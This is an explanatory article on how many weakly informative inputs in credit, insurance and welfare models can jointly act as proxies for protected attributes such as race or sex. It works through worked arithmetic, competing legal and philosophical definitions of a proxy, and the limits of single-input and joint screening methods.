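# Can explanation tools find proxies for protected attributes in models with hundreds of weak inputs?

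## Proxies and models with hundreds of weak inputs

A predictive model is a formula or program that estimates something unknown about a person from facts already on record. Lenders use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay, insurers to estimate how much a policyholder will claim, and welfare agencies to estimate whether a recipient has broken the benefit rules. Each fact the model receives, such as income, months at the current address or number of late payments, is called an input, or feature. Developers run a training algorithm on past cases with known outcomes, and the algorithm adjusts how much each input counts until the model's estimates fit those outcomes well.

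A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that the law forbids or limits as a basis for decisions. Which characteristics are protected depends on the statute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that supervises consumer lenders, lists those for credit in its *Supervisory Highlights* (2025): race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, the receipt of public assistance and the good-faith exercise of consumer credit rights. Discrimination is called disparate treatment when a decision is based on a protected attribute or a stand-in for it, and disparate impact when a neutral practice has unequal and unjustified effects.

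The simplest guard against disparate treatment is a blind model, one trained without the protected attribute as an input. Federal regulation has long pushed US lenders toward such models. The 2008 text of *§ 202.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* barred creditors from taking a prohibited basis into account "in any system of evaluating the creditworthiness of applicants". European insurers came under similar pressure in 2011, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled that sex-based premiums were incompatible with equal treatment, even though sex helps to predict claims (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, 2024). Rotterdam ranked welfare recipients for fraud investigation with a model whose 315 inputs did not include race, ethnicity or place of birth, according to Lighthouse Reports and WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The inputs did include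 age and gender, according to Lighthouse Reports, which obtained the model file and training data.

### From one obvious proxy to many faint ones

Leaving a protected attribute out of a model does not remove the information, because other inputs can carry it. A proxy is an input, or a set of inputs, that stands in for the attribute. The familiar proxies are single inputs that anyone can spot by name, such as the ZIP codes, surnames and occupations listed in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026). Redlining, the refusal of US financial firms to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods, worked through location alone. Some single proxies are close to perfect. In the 1994 US census extract that Weerts and colleagues examine, the category "Husband" covers 19,715 men and one woman.

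A model can discriminate by proxy without anyone intending it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank that trains a model on twenty years of loan data that doesn't include skin colour. People from one postcode often defaulted, so the model marks down applicants from that postcode. If the postcode also correlates with racial origin, the bank ends up rejecting people of one origin because of an apparently neutral fact.

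Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that deleting the postcode too does little when the protected attribute helps to predict the outcome and no permitted input captures the reason more directly. The model then learns to use "less intuitive proxies". In their example, a life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for access to testing for certain cancer-related gene variants. Membership predicts claims because it is correlated with genetic risk, and the insurer may never notice the connection.

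That is still one input, and a suspicious reviewer might catch it. A diffuse proxy is made of many inputs, none of which reveals much about the attribute on its own. Weerts and colleagues use the wider term "complex proxy" for any set of inputs that jointly reveals the attribute. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give two examples of diffuse proxies in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. In the first, visiting pinterest.com had a small correlation with being female in the United States when they wrote. The correlation was far too small to classify anyone, but the many such visits in a full browsing history together make gender fairly easy to predict. In the second, a hypothetical start-up predicts income from DNA. The genome encodes ancestry, which correlates with income in some countries, and deleting a few genetic markers would not remove the information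 about ancestry.

### Two hundred inputs at 55 to 45

A small calculation shows how weakly each input can indicate group membership. Suppose a population is split evenly between groups A and B, and a model has 200 yes/no inputs. Each input is "yes" for 55% of group A and 45% of group B. Within each group the inputs are independent, so among members of A, knowing one answer doesn't help predict another.

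Guessing a person's group from one input (A for yes, B for no) is right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The correlation between the input and the group is 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Any two inputs are related only through the group, so the correlation between them is just 0.10 × 0.10, or 0.01. The 200 inputs form 19,900 pairs, all with correlations of about 0.01. In a sample of 10,000 people, chance alone moves a correlation by about that much, so a table of all the pairs appears to show no relationships.

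Members of A average 110 yes answers and members of B average 90. The standard deviation within each group is about 7, so the averages are almost three standard deviations apart. Guessing A for everyone above 100 and B for everyone below, with a coin toss at exactly 100, is right about 92% of the time. The AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Here it is about 0.98.

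This happens because the distance between the averages grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the scatter grows only with the square root of that number. Quadrupling the number of inputs therefore doubles the distance relative to the scatter.

| Number of inputs | Correct guesses | AUC | Variance in group membership explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.55 | 1% |
| 10 | 62% | 0.67 | 9% |
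| 50 | 76% | 0.84 | 34% |
| 100 | 84% | 0.92 | 50% |
| 200 | 92% | 0.98 | 67% |

The last column comes from a linear model, which predicts group membership (coded 1 for A and 0 for B) as a weighted sum of the inputs. When every input has the same correlation $r$ with the group and every pair of inputs the same correlation $\rho$, the share of variance that the best such model explains is

$$R^2=\frac{n\,r^2}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

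With $r = 0.10$ and $\rho = 0.01$, this reduces to $n/(n+99)$, which is $1/100$ for a single input and $200/299$ (about 0.67) for the full set of 200.

Suppose a lender's score added one point for each yes. No input could change anyone's score by more than a point, yet the average scores of the two groups would differ by 20. Training can produce a similar score without the attribute as an input. If the groups repaid at different rates in the past, for reasons that no other input captures, putting a little weight on each of the 200 inputs improves the predictions. Barocas and colleagues make the strong claim that in large sets of inputs the attribute is usually redundant, and that if a model was using it, retraining without it yields an essentially equivalent model. However, a particular model may not use the information about the attribute that its inputs carry.

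### When the inputs overlap

Assuming independence within each group is generous, because real inputs overlap, as income does with rent and rent with neighbourhood. If the 55-to-45 split stays the same but every pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.01 within each group, the count of 200 answers identifies the group about 79% of the time instead of 92%. Adding more inputs of the same sort would never raise this past about 84%, because the noise they share does not average out. At a within-group correlation of 0.05, the 200 inputs reach only about 67%, and adding thousands more hardly helps.

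Rotterdam's model had a cluster of this kind. Twenty of its 315 inputs concerned a person's Dutch, including speaking, writing, comprehension and the number of appointments about the language requirement. Twenty measures of one skill provide far less information than twenty independent ones, but Lighthouse Reports called language the strongest proxy for ethnicity it could identify. People who struggled with Dutch, as measured by those inputs, were twice as likely as fluent speakers to be flagged for investigation. The city had tried to remove some proxies for ethnicity after an external audit, but others remained.

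Dependence between inputs can also reveal more than the formula allows. For example, two yes/no inputs might always match for members of A and always differ for members of B, with each answer equally common in both groups. Neither input alone correlates with the group, but together they identify it every time. Weerts and colleagues give a more realistic example, a boys' school that later admitted girls. Knowing only that someone attended the school, or only that they are over a certain age, may reveal little about their sex, but every former pupil over that age is a man. A count of yes answers would miss patterns like these, but a model built from decision trees can detect them because it splits people by one input and then by another.

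Not every model contains a diffuse proxy; the risk arises in models with many inputs. Barocas and colleagues note that when researchers choose a small set of inputs to be roughly independent, the protected attribute may have no good proxy among them.

### Facebook Likes in 2013

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) is the best-known demonstration on real data. It used data from 58,466 US volunteers who had shared their Facebook profiles through an app, and covered 55,814 different Likes, which are public endorsements of pages about bands, brands, films and so on. The volunteers had a mean of 170 Likes and a median of 68. The researchers built a table of ones and zeros showing which volunteers had given which Likes, then compressed it into 100 variables, each a weighted blend of Likes that tend to occur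 together. They used ordinary regression to predict each trait from these variables, and tested the predictions on people held out of the fitting.

The AUC was 0.95 for distinguishing African American from white users, 0.93 for men from women, 0.88 for gay from straight men, 0.85 for Democrats from Republicans, and 0.82 for Christians from Muslims. It was lower for distinguishing lesbian from straight women (0.75) and for predicting whether a user's parents had separated before the user turned 21 (0.60). The paper's abstract reports some of these results as rates of correct discrimination, such as "in 95% of cases". Each case is a pair of people, one from each group, so these rates are not the share of individuals whom the model would label correctly.

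The difference is large for rare traits. The study labelled 4.3% of the men gay, based on the "Interested in" field of their profiles. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.88 means that a cut-off low enough to include half the gay men would also include about twice as many straight men as gay men. This accuracy falls well short of identifying individuals, but it is more than enough to shift a group's average score, which is all that a gap between groups requires.

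Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the predictions relied on popular and only mildly informative Likes such as "Britney Spears" and "Desperate Housewives". Kosinski and colleagues also took 500 users with at least 300 Likes each and predicted traits from random subsets of those Likes. Predictions from one random Like were slightly better than guessing, and each further Like helped less than the one before, as in the formula $n/(n+99)$. The ethnicity labels deserve some caution because they came from looking at the profile pictures of 7,000 users.

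A lender could have a business reason to want data like this. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, found that Likes and status updates predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans with a correlation of up to 0.43. The same records can carry information about both income, which a lender may use, and protected attributes, which it may not.

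### Credit models with more than a thousand inputs

Lenders already use models with many more inputs than the 200-input example. In its January 2025 report, the CFPB described examinations of auto lenders, some of whose credit scoring models had "more than a thousand input variables". Many of these variables were alternative data, which lenders have not traditionally used in credit scoring. The examiners saw the number of inputs itself as a risk because it made it hard to monitor whether any of them, "individually or in combination", acted as a proxy for a prohibited basis.

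They found that the lenders had no process for adequately reviewing inputs for fair lending risk before putting them into a model. Lenders kept inputs that made any purported contribution to accuracy, without assessing how large the contribution was, and lacked a clear business justification even for inputs that their own analysis had marked as most predictive of protected attributes. The CFPB told them to review every input before use, both for its relationship to creditworthiness and for whether it might operate as a proxy. (It has since narrowed its approach to fair lending: in April 2026 it finalized a rule that drops disparate impact under the credit act, as Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reported.)

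These findings are about controls, and the CFPB did not report a diffuse proxy in any of the models. It keeps the lenders anonymous, so readers can't tell how many it examined. Still, arithmetic gives some support to its concern. With 1,000 independent inputs, each can be much weaker than in the example above. If each is "yes" for 52% of one group and 48% of the other, a correlation of 0.04 with the group, the count of yes answers still identifies the group about 90% of the time. Overlap among real inputs would lower that figure, but nobody can tell by how much from a list of the inputs' names.

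## Deciding what to show: that inputs predict the attribute, or that the model uses it

An examiner with a lender's data and some record of applicants' race could measure how well a thousand inputs predict race. Even near-perfect predictions would not show that the lender's score relies on this information. Four claims are easy to confuse: (1) the inputs can predict the protected attribute, (2) the model's score correlates with it, (3) the score depends on the inputs that encode it, and (4) those inputs help the model only because they encode it. Each claim needs different evidence, and each can be true when the next is false.

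### Four claims and the evidence for each

To establish proxy capacity, an auditor trains a separate model to predict the attribute from the inputs and checks its accuracy on people who weren't in the training data. Weerts and colleagues suggest using the same type of model as the deployed one, so that the check can detect any pattern the deployed model could. In the earlier example, a model that predicts the group from the 200 yes/no inputs has an AUC of about 0.98. Yet a score computed from the same inputs can be uncorrelated with the group. Suppose the score adds a point for each yes among the first 100 inputs and subtracts a point for each yes among the other 100. Members of group A average 55 yes answers in each half and members of group B average 45, so the score averages zero in both groups.

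An auditor can show that a score correlates with the attribute using only the scores and group labels, but the correlation doesn't reveal which inputs are responsible. Suppose the auditor suspects that ZIP code stands in for race, but the model ignores ZIP code and scores people on income alone. If incomes differ by race, scores will too, even though changing someone's ZIP code would never change their score. When a model isn't given race, its scores can correlate with race across a population only if the inputs it uses jointly carry information about race. Claiming that the model depends on such inputs therefore adds little unless the auditor names them, which is hard when the information is spread over hundreds of inputs.

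To test whether a model uses the suspected inputs, an investigator can change them, hold everything else fixed and see whether the output changes. This can expose dependence that a comparison of group averages would miss. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical bank that offers loans in mostly white ZIP codes. To mask this, the bank also makes offers to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and will probably decline. The offers no longer correlate with race, but the bank still bases them on ZIP codes that reveal it.

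A model can depend on an input that encodes race even when the input is useful for another reason. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives the example of predicting sickle cell anaemia from a genetic test for the allele behind it. The allele is associated with race, so the test result has some proxy capacity, and the model depends on it heavily. But the result predicts the disease because of biology, whatever the patient's race. Prince and Schwarcz make a similar point with their life insurer example. The Facebook group in it focuses on African Americans, so charging members more would probably hurt Black applicants disproportionately. But if factors such as income and access to healthcare explain any racial difference in life expectancy, they argue, membership would predict claims equally well after controlling for race, which makes it a proxy for genetic risk and not for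 race.

To test whether inputs help only because they encode the attribute, an auditor can add the attribute to the model, or fit the model within a single group, and check whether the inputs still predict the outcome. Adding the attribute can give misleading results when inputs are correlated. Tschantz describes two variables that are both identical to the outcome. Ridge regression, a method that penalises large weights, gives either variable a weight of 1 when it is alone and 0.5 when both are present. Whichever one the auditor treats as the protected attribute, the other loses half its weight and looks like a proxy. Lasso, a method that sets many weights to exactly zero, may give either variable a weight of zero.

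### Four definitions and the 200-input score

Published definitions of a proxy combine these claims in different ways and are usually written for a single conspicuous input. We can see how they apply to a diffuse proxy by using the earlier score of one point per yes and assuming that a lender approves everyone who scores above 100.

Datta and colleagues require association plus causal influence. They treat a model as a program and split it into an intermediate calculation and everything that follows. The intermediate result counts as a proxy in use if it is strongly associated with the attribute and has enough influence on the output. To measure influence, they swap one person's intermediate result for a random other person's and record how often the decision changes. They measure the association between the result $X$ and the attribute $Z$ as

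$$d(X,Z)=1-\frac{H(X\mid Z)+H(Z\mid X)}{H(X,Z)}$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A value of 0 means independence and 1 means that each perfectly predicts the other. Datta and colleagues insist on prediction in both directions because, given enough inputs, almost any attribute can be predicted from the full set. A one-way rule would therefore rule out most machine-learned models.

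Under the two-way rule, an auditor's verdict on the 200-input score could depend on which stage of the calculation they examined. A single input's association with the group is about 0.004. The count of yes answers identifies the group 92% of the time, but its association is only about 0.12 because knowing someone's group leaves their exact count uncertain. The approval decision depends only on that count, yet its association is about 0.43.

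Searching for proxies is also a problem because, in a linear score, the software can treat the sum of any subset of inputs as an intermediate calculation, and 200 inputs have about $10^{60}$ subsets. The sum of all 200 is easy to check because it is the whole score, but in a real model only some of the inputs would carry the attribute. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation misses cases where many separate expressions have weak influence individually but high influence together. When they tried it on a decision tree trained on census data without gender, the proxy that stood out was a single split on relationship status.

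Weerts and colleagues treat proxy capacity and proxy use as separate tests. A diffuse proxy easily passes the capacity test, but use is harder to test. With one input, such as the census category "Husband", the auditor changes a single value and checks whether the score changes. With 200 inputs, it isn't clear which to change. A typical member of A has 20 more yes answers than a typical member of B, so turning one into the other means choosing 20 answers to flip, and if the model's weights are unequal, the change in score depends on which 20 are flipped. Weerts and colleagues describe the same difficulty with photographs. Pixels jointly reveal skin colour, but testing whether a model uses it would require images that differ only in skin colour.

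Tschantz compares these and other definitions and finds no set of conditions that is clearly necessary and sufficient. The more of the relationships that hold, and the stronger they are, the better the term "proxy discrimination" fits. He also warns of "proxy fishing", in which an auditor could call almost any input a proxy, because many variables correlate at least weakly with race and some algorithms give a little weight to any input that helps. He suggests prioritizing the inputs with the most capacity or the largest effect on the output. That would work for a ZIP code, but every input in a diffuse proxy would rank near the bottom.

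In another view, often attributed to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, a proxy predicts the outcome only through group membership. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes the worry that a model might include an input as a substitute for a demographic trait that predicts performance, "not because it helps predict performance" itself. To test for this, Federal Reserve staff linked the credit records of 301,536 people to demographic data from the Social Security Administration and built a scoring model. They then refitted the model on people of one race. An input that only stands in for race can't help predict the outcome within that group, so its weight should be small.

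Scores hardly changed, and the report concluded that none of the inputs was a proxy for race to any substantive degree. Black people's scores still averaged 28.3 points below those of non-Hispanic white people on a scale of 0 to 100. A similar test for age found that the length of a person's credit history was partly a proxy for age but also predicted repayment within age groups.

This approach handles a diffuse proxy better than the others because refitting tests all the inputs at once. If group membership alone determines risk in the 200-input example, all 200 weights fall to about zero within group A, and nobody has to specify in advance which inputs form the proxy. Dropping inputs one at a time would reveal much less. When the Federal Reserve tried that, removing a single input typically moved a group's average score by a point or less, because the inputs were highly correlated.

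However, the word "only" leaves out mixed cases. An input with a small effect of its own and a small proxy component keeps some weight after refitting, and tiny changes across hundreds of weights are hard to distinguish from sampling noise. Comparing the group gap in scores before and after refitting makes more sense than comparing the weights one by one.

### The dispute over what makes something a proxy

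The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson uses the term "hard proxy problem" for the conceptual question behind these definitions, which is when a feature's relationship to a protected class is meaningful enough to make the feature a proxy. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, sorts the existing answers into statistical, historical and intentional accounts, and argues that each misses plausible cases.

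Prince and Schwarcz define a proxy statistically, as an input whose link to the protected attribute explains why it predicts the outcome. This definition fits the Facebook group well. Hellman objects that it fails for a bank whose algorithm has no data on race but relies on ZIP code, and so turns away Black and Latino borrowers disproportionately. ZIP code would still predict repayment after controlling for race, because it also correlates with wealth and income. The objection is weaker than it looks because Hellman takes Prince and Schwarcz to mean that the link must be the only source of predictive power, but their article says "at least in part". ZIP code would therefore still count as a proxy if controlling for race removed only some of its predictive power.

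In Johnson's historical account, a feature is a proxy when discrimination against a group began the chain of causes that explains why using the feature picks out the people it does. The feature need not currently correlate with membership in the group. This definition covers the ZIP code but probably not the Facebook group, since people at genetic risk would seek each other out even in a society that had never discriminated against them.

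The intentional account comes from US constitutional law. In 1979 the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts hiring preference for veterans, 97.7% of whom were men. It held that the preference would count as sex discrimination only if legislators had adopted it because of its effect on women. By that standard, machine-learned models contain almost no proxies unless someone deliberately builds them in.

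Hellman argues that all three accounts describe real uses of the word "proxy", and that no fact about proxies settles which is correct. For Hellman, the more useful question is when a decision based on an input should be treated as if it were based on the protected attribute. The answer depends on whether discrimination is defined by the decision-maker's reasons or by what caused the decision, and on why the law protects some attributes. Hellman favours the causal view, and holds that the law protects race and sex because treating people differently on those grounds is especially likely to demean them. On this view, an input must have a similar social meaning to count as a proxy.

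A diffuse proxy might well fail that test. Visiting a website doesn't demean anyone, and it is hard to see what 200 such facts express together if even the lender can't perceive the pattern. Johnson's account could include a diffuse proxy, but someone would have to trace the history behind the pattern. Explanation tools can help measure capacity, gaps and dependence, but they can't settle what the pattern expresses or what history lies behind it.

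### Why a blind model puts extra weight on other inputs

The mechanism that produces proxies in a blind model is less controversial. Suppose an outcome $y$ depends on a permitted input $x$ and a protected attribute $a$:

$$y = 0.5x + 1a$$

Suppose also that a regression of $a$ on $x$ has a slope of 0.2, so each extra unit of $x$ comes with 0.2 more of $a$ on average. A linear model trained on both variables recovers the weights 0.5 and 1. In data without $a$, the outcome rises by 0.7 for each extra unit of $x$. Of this, 0.5 comes from $x$ itself and $1 \times 0.2$ comes from the attribute that tends to accompany it. Training chooses the weight that fits the data best, which is

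$$0.5 + 1 \times 0.2 = 0.7$$

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. It helps a lender who only wants accurate predictions, because a blind model predicts better with a weight of 0.7 than with the "true" weight of 0.5.

An input can gain weight this way even if it has no effect of its own. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, imagine loan officers who use salary and race, but not ZIP code, to set interest rates. A model trained on their decisions with race left out of the inputs gives ZIP code a weight in proportion to its correlation with race, and so recreates redlining. Grabowicz and colleagues call this induced discrimination, defined as a change in the influence of inputs associated with the protected attribute.

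The same thing happens with many inputs, except that the extra weight is divided among them. Return to the 200 yes/no inputs and suppose that members of A are 10 points riskier than members of B, and that nothing else affects risk. Every input's true weight is zero. A blind linear model does the best it can by estimating group membership from the answers and multiplying by 10. Since the inputs are interchangeable, they share the weight equally, and each yes adds

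$$\frac{10\,r}{1+(n-1)\rho}=\frac{10\times 0.10}{1+199\times 0.01}\approx 0.33 \text{ points}$$

The 20 extra yes answers from members of A raise their predicted risk by about 6.7 points. The blind model reproduces 67% of the true gap, which is also the share of variance in group membership that the inputs explain.

| Number of inputs | Points added by each yes | Gap reproduced, out of 10 points |
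|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 200 | 0.33 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 9.1 |

As the number of inputs grows, each weight shrinks while the gap widens. A reviewer who looks for large weights would find the 1,000-input model the least suspicious in the table, although it comes closest to scoring people by group. Overlap among the inputs reduces the effect. If every pair also has a correlation of 0.01 within each group, 200 inputs reproduce a gap of about 4 points.

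### Are blind models bound to find proxies?

Prince and Schwarcz think proxy discrimination is "virtually inevitable" when the attribute helps to predict the outcome and no permitted input measures the true cause more directly. This is because training algorithms search for inputs that correlate with the outcome, whatever the reason for the correlation.

The condition can hold for two reasons. First, the attribute may be the cause of the outcome, as with the gene for Huntington's disease. An insurer's model without genetic test results could use visits to a support group's website as a proxy. Second, the cause may be something that nobody can yet measure well. Young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, and care is hard to quantify, so a car insurer's model without sex as an input will tend to use proxies for sex. Sensors that record sudden braking could eventually make those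 proxies unnecessary.

Prince and Schwarcz contrast these cases with an employer who needs tall workers but has no data on height. A model might infer applicants' sex from their Netflix viewing, and their height from their sex. Adding height to the data would make these inferences unnecessary, and Prince and Schwarcz concede that this indirect kind of proxying may well decline as data sets grow.

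One reply is that the condition may not hold. If the permitted inputs already account for everything that the attribute would predict, its weight in the full model is zero, so it has no weight to pass on to other inputs. The Federal Reserve's results for race look like an example, but they are weak evidence about newer models because the Federal Reserve's model had only 19 inputs, none of which had a correlation with race above 0.1. Even if all 19 had reached 0.1 and overlapped no more than the inputs in the table, they would have explained only 16% of the variance in race.

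Better data may not remove every reason for a model to use proxies. Prince and Schwarcz point out that women's longer lives reflect hormones, measurable habits such as smoking, and social roles that are hard to measure. A life insurer could add data on smoking, and its model might still predict better by inferring sex. They accept that it is immensely difficult, if not impossible, to predict how far a particular model will do this.

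The inputs and the algorithm also limit how much a blind model can recover about the attribute. It can't recover more than its inputs reveal, which in the table is almost nothing for one input. Weerts and colleagues note that a model penalised for complexity may use more informative inputs instead of a proxy. A penalty that sets small weights to zero could remove much of a diffuse proxy, particularly when training data are scarce, whereas ridge regression would keep all of it at reduced strength. "Inevitable" is therefore fair for a flexible model with hundreds of inputs, plenty of data and an important cause that none of the inputs measures, but too strong for blind models in general.

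An auditor can partly check whether the condition holds by adding the attribute to the model. If predictions improve, the permitted inputs had not captured everything that the attribute predicts. If they don't improve, the inputs may measure the true causes, or they may reveal the attribute so well that adding it brings no new information. Refitting the model within a single group helps to distinguish these cases, because only inputs that measure the causes will still predict who defaults.

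## Screening the inputs, one at a time and together

Lenders usually review a model's inputs before anyone examines the model. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how US lenders do this. Reviewers typically start by checking the inputs' names for protected attributes and for anything with no intuitive link to creditworthiness. They then measure how strongly each remaining input is associated with a protected attribute. One regulator said that lenders often sort the inputs into red, yellow and green lists. Models may not use red inputs, yellow ones need further analysis, and green ones have a clear, defensible relationship to credit.

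Lenders choose the cut-offs between colours themselves. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that regulators had offered "no concrete, crispy, guidance".

### The measures behind the lists

Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Mutual information measures how much an input's value reduces uncertainty about the attribute:

$$I(X;Z)=\sum_{x,z}p(x,z)\log_2\frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)}$$

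It is zero when the input $X$ and the attribute $Z$ are independent, and it can detect curved relationships that correlation misses. Cramér's V, which is meant for categories, compares a table of counts with the counts expected if the input and the attribute were unrelated, and scales the difference to run from 0 to 1. A reviewer can also treat the input as a score and calculate its AUC for picking out group members.

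For one of the 200 yes/no inputs in the earlier example, correlation and Cramér's V are both 0.10, mutual information is 0.007 bits and the AUC is 0.55. An input like that could easily end up on a green list.

All four measures average over the whole population, so they can understate a link that holds for only some people. Weerts and colleagues calculated mutual information for the 1994 census extract, on a scale where 1 means two variables are interchangeable. The highest score was 0.271, between relationship status and sex, even though the category "Husband" reveals sex almost perfectly. They found this category in the table of counts.

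### Sharma's test for revealing values

Sharma proposes a test that uses the most revealing part of an input instead of an average. For a categorical input, the reviewer calculates the share of group members among people with each value. For a numeric input, the reviewer first splits the range into regions, such as ten with equal numbers of people. The input counts as a proxy if the share for any value or region reaches a threshold $T$.

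A fixed threshold would treat groups of different sizes unequally. A region where 95% of people belong to a group is weaker evidence of a link if the group makes up 80% of the population than if it makes up 3%. Sharma therefore fixes the strength of evidence, $B$, which is how many times more common the region is among members than among non-members. If the group's share of the population is $\pi$, the threshold is

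$$T=\frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

Sharma uses $B = 19$ as an illustration, because that much evidence turns even odds into a 95% probability. For a group that makes up 20% of the population, the odds of membership start at 1 to 4. Multiplying by 19 gives 19 to 4, so the threshold is 19/23, or 0.826.

Sharma compared the test with the averaging measures on synthetic samples of 10,000 people. In one input, the "smooth ramp", group membership became steadily more common as the value rose. Another had a "local pocket" of members in one tenth of the range, near the middle. A third was a yes/no input that was "yes" for only 1% of people. The table shows the average results when the most revealing region of each input had a true strength of 19.

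| Synthetic input | Sharma's statistic | Mutual information | Cramér's V | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth ramp | 0.81 | 0.204 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| Local pocket | 0.78 | 0.098 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Rare value | 0.74 | 0.009 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

Correlation and AUC miss the local pocket because it lies near the middle of the range, so members' values are, on average, close to other people's. Cramér's V still detects it clearly, so the case against averages is weaker for the pocket than for the rare value. Sharma's statistic stays on roughly the same scale for all three inputs, partly because the experiment defined strength by the concentration in one region. All three averages are below 0.826, so an input exactly at the limit would usually pass. At a strength of 40, all three exceed the threshold.

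The test and the averages serve different purposes. The rare value in the table covers only about 4% of the group's members, so it could hardly change the group's average score. But a model could still use it to single out those few people, which is the risk that concerns Sharma.

On the 1994 census extract, the test flagged "Husband" for men, "Wife" for women and several countries of birth for racial groups. Mutual information was worse at identifying countries. It gave its highest score for Asian and Pacific Islander people to birth in the United States, which makes membership less likely. The test also flagged birth in Ecuador for the category "Other" race, although only 12 of the 45 people born there (27%) belonged to it. Because that category makes up 0.8% of the data, 27% is strong evidence of a link, but inferring "Other" race from birth in Ecuador would still be wrong for most people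 born there.

The lender chooses $B$, and Sharma suggests using already accepted inputs, such as credit scores, as reference points. That is practical, but it lets a lender set its own pass mark. Sharma works for Upstart, an AI-based lending marketplace that funded the research and has patent applications pending on the methods.

### Adjusting an input instead of deleting it

Sharma also offers an alternative to deleting a flagged input. An "adjuster" uses each person's other inputs to calculate a correction, then adds it to that person's value for the flagged input. The adjuster is trained to reduce the highest concentration of group members without changing the values more than necessary.

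When Sharma lowered $B$ to 3 in data on Californians' incomes, the test flagged education as a proxy for the census category "some other race". The category made up 29% of people without a high-school diploma, compared with about 12% overall. Deleting education reduced the income model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. A neural-network adjuster lowered the highest concentration to 24% while keeping 89% of education's contribution to the AUC, or to 14% while keeping 51%.

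The adjusted input passes the test, but the model also receives the other inputs, so it could in principle work out the correction, subtract it and recover the original. As a set, the inputs therefore reveal exactly as much about race as before. The adjuster relies on the other inputs to jointly reveal group membership. For the synthetic experiment, Sharma built in two inputs that together did this, though each passed the test alone.

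### Two hundred inputs that all pass

In the 200-input example, the groups are equal in size, so the threshold at $B = 19$ is 0.95. Among people who answer yes to any given question, 55% belong to group A. The strength of evidence is 55/45, or about 1.2, so all 200 inputs pass easily, as they would at $B = 3$.

But evidence from independent inputs multiplies. Someone with 108 yes answers has 16 more yeses than noes, and 1.22 to the 16th power is about 25, which exceeds the limit of 19. About 64% of group A have at least 108 yes answers, compared with less than 1% of group B. Sharma acknowledges that inputs can each pass on their own and still reveal the group together, and leaves that risk to tests of the model's outcomes.

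An outside review of Upstart's model ran into the same limit. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) reported that the inputs "standing alone" did not appear to be proxies for race or national origin, but noted inherent limitations in analysing how inputs interact. The final report by Relman Colfax (2024), the law firm that monitored Upstart's lending, found no quantitative evidence of close proxies but did find approval disparities for Black applicants. Differences in creditworthiness, a diffuse proxy or both could produce such disparities, and reviewing inputs one at a time can't distinguish between these causes.

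### Predicting the attribute from all the inputs

A joint screen checks how well a separate model can predict the protected attribute from all the inputs together in held-out data. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) linked the result to the adverse impact ratio, which is the approval rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the other group. A US rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

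Their measure is the balanced error rate, which averages the error rates for the two groups so that guessing scores 0.5. Suppose a lender approves 40% of the disadvantaged group and 50% of the other, a ratio of exactly 0.8. An observer could use the decisions to guess group membership, assigning everyone approved to the advantaged group and everyone rejected to the disadvantaged one. The guess would be wrong for 40% of the disadvantaged group and 50% of the other, a balanced error of 0.45. In general, if the lender approves a share $\beta$ of the disadvantaged group, a ratio of 0.8 corresponds to a balanced error of

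$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{\beta}{8}$$

A model with a lower ratio at the same $\beta$ would give the observer an even lower error. So if no method can predict the group from the inputs with an error at or below this threshold, no model built on those inputs can have a ratio of 0.8 or less at that approval rate. An auditor can reach this conclusion without seeing the lender's model.

Feldman and colleagues tried the screen on a firefighters' promotion exam, German credit records and the 1994 census extract, both as they were and altered to hide the attribute. When a dataset passed the screen, the models they trained on it had ratios above 0.8, except in a few cases very close to the threshold.

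The guarantee depends on the auditor finding the best possible predictor. Their experiments used three fairly simple methods, and they note that a better classifier would make the test more sensitive. The guarantee also weakens when approvals are rare. If a lender approves 1% of one group and nobody from the other, the ratio of approval rates is zero, but the balanced error is 0.495, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) proves more generally that a high balanced error alone doesn't rule out disparate impact.

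### When almost every dataset raises an alarm

The joint screen catches the diffuse proxy that single-input tests miss. With 200 inputs, the balanced error is about 0.08, far below the 0.45 threshold. But just three of those inputs would bring the error down to about 0.43, so the screen will flag almost any rich dataset.

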